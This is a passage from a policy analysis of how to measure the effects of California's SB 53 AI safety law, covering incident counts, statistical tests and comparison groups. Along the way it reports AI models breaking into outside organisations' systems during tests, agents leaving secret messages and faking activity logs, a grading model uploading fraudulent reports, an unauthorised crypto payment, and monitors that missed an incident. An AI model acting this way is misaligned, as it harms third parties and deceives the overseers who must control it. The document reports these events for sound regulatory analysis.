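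The monitor can also make its core indicators last longer by wording them around a purpose instead of a technology. "Did an outside evaluator test the most capable model that the company was using?" will probably still make sense in 2031, whereas a question about chatbots may not. But broader wording requires more judgment from coders, who have to decide what counts as a test and which model is the most capable. The monitor should record these decisions in its codebook, because a coder who later interprets the same words differently can make new figures incomparable with earlier ones.

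## What can counts of reported safety incidents show?

The number of reported incidents will probably attract more attention than any other figure in a state's annual report. Readers will be tempted to treat a rise as a sign of growing danger and a fall as a sign that the law is working. Neither reading is safe, because the number of reports depends on four things:

reports = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share reported

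Exposure is the amount of activity that could lead to an incident, such as the hours that AI agents spend working. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The share detected is the proportion of incidents that the company notices, and the share reported is the proportion of noticed incidents that it tells the state about.

In this invented example, all four factors are known:

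| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours (millions) | 10 | 15 |
| Incidents per million hours | 2 | 1 |
| True incidents | 20 | 15 |
| Share detected | 40% | 80% |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 50% | 50% |
| Reports | 4 | 6 |

The incident rate halved, and true incidents fell from 20 to 15 even though agents worked more. But the companies became better at noticing incidents, so the share of incidents that reached the state doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, and reports rose from four to six. A state that saw only the number of reports, in the last row, would conclude that safety had got worse. If companies had instead stopped checking their records, reports would have fallen whatever happened to safety.

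### How detection changed the count in 2026

Anthropic's experience shows how quickly detection can change a count of incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 test runs and within a day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

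In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A count by discovery date would have shown no incidents in the first half of 2026 and four in the next two months. All four had happened before the first search ended, and the increase would have been due entirely to Anthropic's searches.

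OpenAI also took months to find incidents or make them public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 on the company's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

SB 53 gives developers no direct reason to look harder for incidents, because the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it. A developer that never searches its records may never have anything to report.

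### Did companies have to report the attacks?

The count also depends on what the law defines as an incident. The statutory definition, which CounselStack reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
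- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind, deception, is easy to overlook. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions only incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. But the Hugging Face attack could have qualified only as deception, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

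Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that ground soon after the attack. They thought the exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability rather than elicit deception. KQED took the opposite view. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They expected the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet.

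In late August, METR reported more evidence of deception, according to Mission Local: the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The state official had told legislators that the attack fell below the threshold on 10 August, before METR published this. The finding strengthens the case for reporting, but it doesn't settle whether the attack demonstrated greater catastrophic risk.

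Anthropic's incidents seem further from meeting the definition. The company found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions, and nobody was hurt. An incident at OpenAI on 6 October is harder to classify. A model that the company used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. This looks like deception of the developer, but again, whether it is reportable depends on the last condition. Two companies with the same incident could reasonably disagree about whether to report it, and the state's total would then include only one of the two.

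### A wider definition

While debating SB 53, California legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Newsom sought to broaden the definition in his September order, CalMatters reported.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has suggested wording to extend the law to any model behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents would probably meet that test. On the state's reading of the current law, the Hugging Face attack does not count, and Anthropic's incidents probably don't either. The new wording would therefore probably raise the count for these five events from zero to five, with no change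 in what the models did.

The state would also need a rule for what counts as one incident. When four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, Anthropic counted them as one incident. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, so the state could record one incident or five. OpenAI also published a single report about a model that had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

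Officials and companies have quoted widely varying totals. OpenAI listed 19 incidents in October, while the governor's November announcement, published in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), referred to "dozens" in which models had escaped tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. None of these figures counts reports under SB 53, and joining them into a series would be misleading.

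OpenAI's own list gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and findings that challenge the company's assumptions, so a common but familiar problem may never appear on it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models".

### The arithmetic of small counts

Even if the definition and the companies' detection methods stayed the same, chance could move a small count a long way. Suppose a state receives four reports in one year and nine in the next. If the underlying rate of reports has not changed, each of the 13 reports was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin that could land on heads or tails. The probability that nine or more of the 13 fall in the second year is:

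(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 ≈ 0.13

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 heads from 13 tosses, and 8,192 is the number of possible sequences. The probability is one-sided because it includes only rises. Chance alone would produce a rise at least this lopsided about 13 times in 100, so the state could not be confident that anything had changed, even though its count had more than doubled.

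The calculation has to allow for chance in both years, because the true average could easily have been six or seven reports a year even though the first year had only four. An analyst who assumed that the average was exactly four would calculate that nine or more reports would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, which makes the rise look more unusual than it is. When chance in both years is included, reports would have to triple from four to 12 before the probability of so large a rise, with no change in the true average, fell below 5 per cent, a common threshold for statistical significance. With ten times as many reports, a rise from 40 to 90 would have a probability below one in 100,000.

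A year without reports is also weak evidence that incidents are rare. If reports arrive independently at an average of *m* a year, the probability of receiving none in a year is e⁻ᵐ, which is about 0.05 when *m* is three. A year with no reports is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true average of up to about three reports a year. If only one incident in five is reported to the state, three reports a year would mean 15 incidents.

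These calculations test only whether chance could explain a rise. Suppose a wider legal definition raised the count from zero in the first year to five in the second, as in the example of the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents. Under an unchanged rate, the probability of all five reports falling in the second year is 1/32, or about 0.03, so the rise would count as statistically significant. The rate of reports would have changed, but only because the law used a wider definition.

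The calculations also assume that one incident does not make another more likely. But AI incidents can cluster, because many copies of a model may run in the same faulty environment. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had left internet access open by mistake. Clustering makes large swings in the count more common, so the probability of a rise from four to nine by chance is probably higher than 0.13.

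### What to divide by

A government could divide the number of reported incidents by a measure of exposure, but the choice of measure can determine whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose reports rise from six to nine while the number of frontier models stays at three, users increase from 200 million to 300 million, and agent hours increase from 10 million to 30 million. Reports per model would rise by half, reports per user would stay the same, and reports per agent hour would fall by half.

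The number of models is easy to find but doesn't reflect how much each one is used. The number of users is a poor measure for the 2026 attacks because they happened in internal tests, some with models that had no public users. Agent hours are a better measure, since an agent that works for longer has more opportunities to cause harm. The seven Claude runs involved in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

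Some hours are riskier than others, however. An hour spent trying to break into a computer with the safety filters off is more dangerous than an hour spent answering customers' questions. This made a large difference in Anthropic's two searches. The first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million. After the wider search, the total was four in about 481 million transcripts, or about eight per billion. The first rate is some 2,500 times the second, mainly because the first search covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, while the second included vast numbers of records from less risky work.

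A state should ask companies how many hours their AI agents run in each of a few categories, such as cybersecurity tests, other internal work and public use. SB 53 does not require these figures in an incident report. The state should also publish the number of incidents alongside any rate per agent hour, because the rate can fall while the harm grows. If agent hours triple and incidents double, the rate falls by a third even though twice as many incidents have occurred. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

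### What anonymised totals hide

With so few companies covered, one of them can determine the total. Six reports could mean one incident at each of six companies or six incidents at one. If one company goes from five reports to one while another goes from one to five, the total stays the same, and readers of an anonymised report will not see either change.

The total also doesn't show which companies reported nothing. Before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters wrote that Rishi Bommasani's research group had found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents. If that pattern continues, the total will mostly describe the companies that report regularly. A company that reports nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice those it had, or decided that none met the definition.

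California's annual report covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has reviewed since the previous report, rather than those that occurred during the year, according to CounselStack's copy of the reporting section. A backlog could therefore move incidents from one year's total to the next. Cal OES also receives reports from the public, and one widely publicised event could produce dozens of them. It should count public reports separately and remove duplicates so that they don't inflate the total.

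Even an anonymised total can reveal how many incidents a company reported. If only two companies filed reports, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

### Aviation and medical devices

Two older American reporting systems have received far more reports than any AI agency, and the agencies that run them warn against treating the counts as rates. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report unsafe events, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. To encourage reporting, the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person who committed it reports it to NASA within ten days.

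NASA cautions that the number of reports about a problem cannot show how common the problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some groups and kinds of event are more likely to produce reports than others. NASA says the number can only set a minimum. If 800 pilots report separate departures from their assigned altitude, at least 800 probably occurred, but the true number could be far higher.

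Mandatory reporting does not solve this problem by itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their medical devices, and it receives more than two million device reports a year. The FDA also warns that these reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody may have confirmed that the device caused the event, and the agency does not know how often people use each device. More reports would not fix the last problem, because calculating a rate also requires the number of uses.

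Counts of reported incidents can mislead badly, as they did with the power morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a tiny incision. If a woman having fibroids removed has an undetected uterine cancer, the tool can spread it. Surgeons had used morcellators for about two decades before the FDA received its first report of this in late 2013, according to a 2017 investigation by the US Government Accountability Office. A patient's case then attracted wide publicity and hundreds of reports followed, though the danger had existed all along. To estimate the risk, the FDA used published studies of patients, which, unlike the reports, included the total number of women who had surgery. It concluded that about one in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma, a type of cancer.

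### What incident reports are good for

The morcellator reports gave a poor estimate of the risk, but they alerted the FDA to it. A single report can reveal a new hazard even if nobody knows how many similar events have gone unreported.

NASA's system grew out of a failure to pass on such a report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

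OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic, a competitor, to find three break-ins that it had not known about. Anthropic's reports described causes that other companies could check for in their own tests. The test environments had unintended internet access, and the instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic also found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed its most worrying incident, because Claude's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

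The explanation of an incident can change as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models behave in ways their developers did not intend. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. A state that recorded only the first explanation might have told other companies to fix their networks but not to examine their models. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to.

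The short description that SB 53 requires may also leave out what others most need to know. Arnold and Llerena list details it would probably omit, including how difficult it was to escape the test environment, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning. California could ask for these details and publish the common causes without naming companies.

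The state could also ask for the date on which the company discovered each incident, which SB 53 does not list. The gap between an incident and its discovery would show how quickly companies notice the problems they eventually find. For Anthropic's fourth incident, the gap was about seven months. An average of these gaps would still leave out incidents that nobody has found, and it could rise when a company searches its old records thoroughly for the first time. The state should therefore publish how each incident was discovered, so that readers can distinguish slow detection from a new search of old records.

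## Does a change after a law takes effect show that the law caused it?

Road accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut in 1955, the state's highest total of the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, and for 60 days after a second conviction. The next year, 284 people died. Ribicoff said that the programme had saved 40 lives and was "definitely worthwhile".

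*The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) tested that claim. Courts and officials did crack down, suspending 5,398 licences for speeding in the first half of 1956, compared with 231 in the same months of 1955. But deaths might have fallen without the crackdown.

Campbell and Ross first looked at a longer series, from 1951 to 1959. Deaths varied widely from year to year. The fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise the year before, and only slightly larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958, so it could have been an ordinary fluctuation.

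The timing of the crackdown made a fall in deaths even more likely. After an unusually bad year, the next is usually less bad, because the chance events behind the peak rarely all recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Ribicoff acted because 1955 was so bad, so deaths would probably have fallen in 1956 even if he had done nothing.

Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Deaths per head fell in all four in 1956, and fell more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut. The data from later years better support the governor's claim. From 1957 to 1959, Rhode Island's death rate rose steadily while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states combined widened. Regression to the mean can explain a drop after a peak, but not a gap that keeps growing for three more years.

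In the most powerful statistical test of these data, a difference this large had a 5 to 7 per cent probability of arising by chance. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had fallen steadily but that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was the reason.

AI laws can also follow bad years. California's November 2026 proposals followed a series of break-ins by AI models. If legislators adopt them in 2027 and incidents then fall, part of the fall may be regression to the mean. However, incident counts regress towards their trend, which may be rising. If AI agents do far more work in 2027, incidents could increase even if 2026 was an unlucky year.

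### Comparing results with the earlier trend

Campbell and Ross used an interrupted time series, which compares outcomes after a law with a continuation of the trend before it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, rank this method among the most powerful designs when researchers cannot assign people or places at random.

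Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give a standard version of the model. With a correction from their 2020 corrigendum and an error term added, it is:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ + εₜ

- Yₜ is the value of the indicator at time *t*.
- T is the time since the series began, and T₀ is the time at which the law takes effect.
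- Xₜ is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards.
- β₀ is the level at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the trend before the law, or the change per period.
- β₂ is the immediate jump when the law takes effect.
- β₃ is the change in the trend after that.
- εₜ is the error, the part of the value that the other terms do not explain.

The counterfactual is β₀ + β₁T, which extends the trend from before the law. The law's estimated effect in any later period is β₂ + β₃(T − T₀).

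Suppose a monitor scores developers' safety disclosures once a year, and a law takes effect at the start of year 4. These scores are invented:

| Year (T) | Law in force? | Score | Earlier trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | No | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 57 | 56 | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | 61 | 60 | 1 |

The average score rose from 46 before the law to 59 after it, a gain of 13 points. But scores were already rising by four points a year. If that trend had continued without the law, they would have reached 56 and then 60, an average of 58, so the gain over the earlier trend is only one point. In the model, β₀ is 40, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1 and β₃ is 0.

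The correction to the model matters when the trend changes. The original equation multiplied β₃ by T instead of by T − T₀. If the score in year 5 had been 63, both models would give an extra two points a year after the law began, but the corrected model would give a jump of one point and the original a β₂ of −7. The −7 is the gap between the two trend lines in year 0, four years before the law, but a reader could easily mistake it for a sharp fall when the law began.

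The most important assumption behind the one-point estimate is that the old trend would have continued without the law, which nobody can check directly. No upward trend can continue forever on a scale that stops at 100. The share of the 12 developers with a published framework, for example, had already reached its maximum before SB 53, so the law could not have raised it.

The model also works only if the law has a clear start date, the method of measurement stays the same, and nothing else that affects the outcome happens at about the same time. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to decide before they see the results whether they expect a jump, a change in trend or a delayed effect. An analyst who chooses afterwards can pick whichever pattern best fits a chance fluctuation.

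Standard versions of the model assume that errors in different periods are independent. In practice, neighbouring values tend to resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation, and Campbell and Ross warn that the usual tests then produce too many significant results. This is a particular problem for safety frameworks, because a company may leave its framework unchanged for three years, and three annual scores of the same text are hardly independent.

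Small differences in scoring can also change the estimate when a series is short. Suppose the scores in years 0 and 3 had been 41 and 51 instead of 40 and 52. The average gain over the trend would be 2.8 points instead of 1. If they had been 39 and 53, later scores would average 0.8 points below the trend. One-point differences between coders could therefore decide whether the law appeared to help or harm.

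Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate the method with Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They had 59 monthly figures, each covering between 600 and 1,100 hospital admissions for acute heart problems. After the ban, admissions were about 11 per cent lower than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. A monitor with six annual scores for a handful of AI companies can expect far less precision.

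### Rival explanations for a change in 2026

Even a clear break from the earlier trend may have a cause other than the law. Campbell and Ross argue that the lack of a controlled experiment weakens a causal claim only to the extent that some other explanation is plausible. A monitor therefore has to look for such explanations and check each one.

Other laws could also explain a change that follows SB 53. Casalme (2026), in *California has new AI safety laws this year*, counted seven California AI laws that took effect in the same week. Some, such as a rule against chatbots posing as doctors, are unlikely to affect safety frameworks. Laws that require the same things as SB 53 are harder to rule out as causes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation through published safety frameworks.

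The effects of such laws can be difficult to separate, as Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework shows. Microsoft wrote in its changelog, as quoted by Zhu, that it made the change "to align with regulatory obligations". This is unusually direct evidence that regulation influenced a company, in this case to loosen a promise. But SB 53 and the EU Code both set a minimum of one review a year, and the changelog entry names neither.

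Public alarm is another possible cause of a change that follows a law. Ziosi and colleagues observe that previously hypothetical risks became documented in the year after SB 53 passed. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An annual indicator of how many companies search their records would therefore have risen in SB 53's first year, but OpenAI's disclosure explains the rise much better than the law does. The monitor can tell this only if it records the exact date of each change, not just the year.

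Companies may also do more safety work because their models are more capable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable in risky areas. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Under a rule like that, faster progress leads to more assessments even without a new law. The monitor could compare the number of assessments with the number of models that met the company's own trigger, but Anthropic dropped this trigger in February 2026, so the comparison would not be consistent before and after that date.

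Early compliance can have the opposite effect and hide a real influence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. In the invented series, if preparing for the law had raised scores by five points from year 3 onwards, the scores would be 40, 44, 48 and 57 before the law, and 61 and 65 after it. The best-fit line through the first four scores is steeper than the true trend and predicts 61 and 66.5 for the last two, so the law would seem to have lowered scores by an average of 0.75 points. If the monitor left year 3 out of the earlier trend, it would find the correct gain of five points.

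A change in measurement can look like a change in behaviour. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over record keeping from the local police. Campbell and Ross note that governments often change their record keeping at the same time as they introduce the policy the records are meant to assess. SB 53 likewise started the duty to report incidents and the official record of them on the same day. Publishing scores may also change companies' behaviour. A company that improves its framework after a poor rating from SaferAI may be responding to the rating rather than the law.

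Finally, legislators may have copied what companies were already doing. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic gave a similar account when it endorsed the bill, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of the law as codifying practices that major companies already claimed to follow. If so, high compliance in 2026 is weak evidence of the law's effect.

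A monitor can test the law's effect better with new duties, such as the duty to justify a material change to a framework, than with duties that copy what companies already did. Zhu found no published account of xAI's three revisions before January 2026, or of its revision in June 2026. If the June changes were material, the duty had not changed xAI's practice by then. This is stronger evidence about the law's effect than the fact that companies such as Anthropic, which already published frameworks before the law, still do.

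### Silent revisions before and after January 2026

Zhu's study also allows a direct comparison of revisions before and after SB 53 took effect, using the strict silent revision rate, which counts material changes that a company's own account omits or mentions only vaguely. Eight revisions have a published rate:

| Revision | New version published | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Before SB 53 took effect** | | |
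| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 56% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 75% |
| **After SB 53 took effect** | | |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 86% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 48% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 71% |

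Companies did not announce 92 of 153 material changes (60 per cent) in the three earlier revisions and 160 of 239 (67 per cent) in the five later ones. Zhu says these figures support no causal claim, though a critic could use them to argue that SB 53 made companies less open.

A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. The analyst ignores the dates, labels any three of the eight rates "before" and the other five "after", and calculates the gap between the two averages. The analyst repeats this for all 56 ways of choosing the three and counts how many produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

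If each revision counts equally, the real averages are 62.7 and 67.8 per cent, a rise of 5.1 points. Of the 56 assignments, 16 (29 per cent) give a rise at least that large, and 34 (61 per cent) give a rise or fall at least that large. The result is similar when larger revisions count for more, as in the comparison of 60 and 67 per cent. In that case, 11 of the 56 assignments (20 per cent) give a rise at least as large as the real one, so a gap like this is unremarkable.

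The test assumes that, if the law had no effect, any of the eight rates could equally well have come before or after January 2026. This is doubtful because the two periods contain different companies. OpenAI appears only before the law, and Microsoft, Meta and Naver only after it. Microsoft's 86 per cent may reflect how the company always writes changelogs, and there is no earlier revision to compare it with.

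Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent. Their average fell by about eight percentage points, although the average for all the companies rose by five.

Another possible explanation is the format in which the two companies described their revisions. Anthropic switched from a list of changes in 2024 to a prose explanation in February 2026, and its rate rose. Google DeepMind switched from prose to a list, and its rate fell. Two companies are too few to show that the format was responsible, but it is consistent with both changes, whereas SB 53 alone cannot explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

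The result also depends on which revisions are included. The comparison leaves out five revisions that Anthropic published with a redline, one before January 2026 and four after, whose rate is zero by definition. If all five are included and every revision counts equally, the average falls from 47 per cent before January 2026 to 38 per cent after. That would be just as poor a basis for praising the law, since the improvement comes from one company's habit of publishing redlines, which began before SB 53.

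An analyst could also choose a measure that suits their view of SB 53. A critic could cite the share of changes that companies did not mention, which rose from 23 to 35 per cent. A supporter could cite the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them, which fell from 78 to 72 per cent across all 12 revisions that Zhu traced.

After SB 53 took effect, companies' accounts still failed to identify between 48 and 86 per cent of the material changes in these five revisions, so the law did not end vague accounts. The figures cannot show that the law made companies less open, or that it had no effect.

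The silent revision rate is also an indirect test of SB 53, because a company could justify a revision, as the law requires, without listing every promise it changed, and its rate would stay the same. A more direct test is to measure how many material revisions came with a published justification, and how quickly it was published.

### Why finding no effect proves little

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With few companies, power is low, so the test can miss a real effect of the law.

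The eight silent revision rates show how low the chance of detecting a real change can be. Suppose companies had become more open after SB 53, and an analyst tested for this using the same permutation test at the usual 5 per cent threshold. With these eight rates, the result would be significant only if the three highest had all come before the law, which would mean the average had fallen by 18 points. An arrangement with a fall of 16 points would not be significant.

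A smaller effect would probably go undetected. Within each period, the rates have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of just under 13 points. By a rough calculation, if SB 53 had cut the average rate by ten points, a standard two-sided t-test on three earlier and five later revisions would detect the cut only about 15 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require around 26 revisions in each period, but Zhu's collection contains only 19 labelled revisions in total, including those with no rate.

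Counting individual promises does not solve the problem. The eight revisions contain 392 material changes, but these are not independent, because a company writes a single account of each revision. If the person who writes it describes changes vaguely, dozens will go unmentioned for the same reason. A test that treated all 392 as independent would exaggerate the evidence. It would put the probability of a rise as large as the one from 60 to 67 per cent at about 8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the permutation test that keeps each revision together.

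More years of data help, but slowly, because the laws cover only a few companies and each company's later revisions depend partly on its earlier ones. A longer wait also gives other laws, incidents and new models more time to affect the results.

A monitor that finds no significant change should therefore publish the range of changes consistent with its data, instead of writing that the law had no effect. For the eight rates, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 28, even if we generously assume that the revisions are independent. These data cannot rule out that SB 53 made companies' accounts much clearer or much vaguer. If the interval ran only from a fall of two points to a rise of two, the monitor could say that the average had barely changed. It would still have to check whether something else, such as growing commercial pressure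 to say less, had cancelled out an improvement that the law had caused.

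## Which comparisons could separate a law's effect from other causes?

Campbell and Ross could compare Connecticut with neighbouring states that had not cracked down on speeding. A monitor of frontier AI has no similar comparison group, because no companies resemble OpenAI and Anthropic in everything except the law that covers them. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' practices or actual harm. Waiting will give a monitor more data, but it will not provide the missing comparison group.

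### Companies above and below the thresholds

The usual way to use a comparison group is difference-in-differences. The analyst takes the change in the group that the law covers and subtracts the change in a group that it does not cover:

estimated effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Subtracting the uncovered group's change from the covered group's change removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as public alarm or better testing tools. The result equals the law's effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law (an assumption called parallel trends) and the law did not affect the uncovered group.

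METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published safety policies. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver are probably the most likely of these to fall below one of SB 53's thresholds, though no official list exists. They make poor comparisons. Anthropic published three revised versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then five more in the first seven months of 2026, according to Zhu's records. Cohere, G42 and Magic had each published a single labelled version. Faster progress in Anthropic's models may explain its extra revisions better than SB 53 does, because Anthropic keeps that policy voluntarily and complies with the law through a separate document. In a difference-in-differences calculation, however, all of the extra revisions would count as an effect of SB 53.

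The law also partly covers smaller frontier developers, because some of SB 53's duties apply regardless of revenue. Other developers may copy the frameworks that large companies publish. In both cases the law affects the comparison group too, so subtracting that group's change removes some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

Regression discontinuity compares companies just above a law's threshold with companies just below it. If the threshold is $500 million in revenue, a company with $510 million probably resembles one with $490 million in most respects, so if the first discloses much more, the law is the likely reason. The method works only if many companies are near the threshold and they can't choose which side they fall on.

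SB 53 fails the first condition and may fail the second. Brookings notes that the law applies to only a handful of companies, and that some observers worry its thresholds could encourage firms to stay just under 10^26 operations or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold. Firms that did so would probably be those most reluctant to disclose, which would bias the comparison. Lowering the revenue threshold would not help much. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, and *SB 53 FAQs*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have met both the compute and revenue thresholds.

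An analyst would also struggle to tell how close each company is to the law's threshold, since Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the subjects on which developers disclose least. Even a successful study would show the law's effect only on companies close to the threshold, not on those far above it, such as OpenAI.

### Foreign companies

Chinese developers look like a more natural comparison because some of them build large models under different laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies in the month before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, while the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, scored 1.12, 1.02 and 0.98. xAI and Meta scored 1.17 and 1.10, close to the Chinese companies' scores, so comparing those two with the Chinese companies would be fairer than comparing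 Anthropic with Alibaba Cloud.

Companies with similar scores in one year may still have different trends. Z.ai had told the institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk. If Z.ai was responding to what American companies now have to publish, subtracting its improvement from that of American companies would understate SB 53's effect.

American companies also faced pressures in 2026 that foreign ones did not. According to CSIS, the White House became more concerned about safety after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. In June the administration set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. A federal testing centre also signed evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. If American companies then published more about their testing,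 these arrangements could be the reason.

Foreign companies also face regulation. South Korea, where Naver is based, has its own AI law, and the EU's rules can apply to any developer that offers a large enough model in Europe.

Another possible comparison is between companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice and those that did not. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent in 2025, but most of the gap came from disclosures about the use of their models, such as usage policies, rather than about risk. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those that were already more open may have found signing easier.

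### States that start at different times

When states adopt a law in different years, researchers can compare the states that already have it with those that don't yet. This works well for restaurant hygiene rules, because a restaurant in New York can carry on as before when California changes its law. But a frontier developer usually publishes one framework for the whole world. OpenAI, for example, has no separate New York framework that stayed the same through 2026 while a California one changed, so New York can't serve as the comparison. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center expects many of these companies to comply with the strictest common standard.

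Other states' rules can affect even the filings that go to a single state. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will have a much shorter deadline than California for reporting critical safety incidents. A company that has written a report to meet the shorter deadline will probably send it to all three states at once. California's average reporting delay could therefore fall sharply even if California's law doesn't change.

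The dates are more useful for predictions about particular duties. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while California and New York only ask companies to disclose whether they use outside assessors. If such audits remain rare through 2027 and every large developer has one in 2028, the Illinois law will be the obvious explanation. The test would no longer be convincing if California adopted its own verification rules before then. It would also show only that companies obtained audits, not that their safety practices improved.

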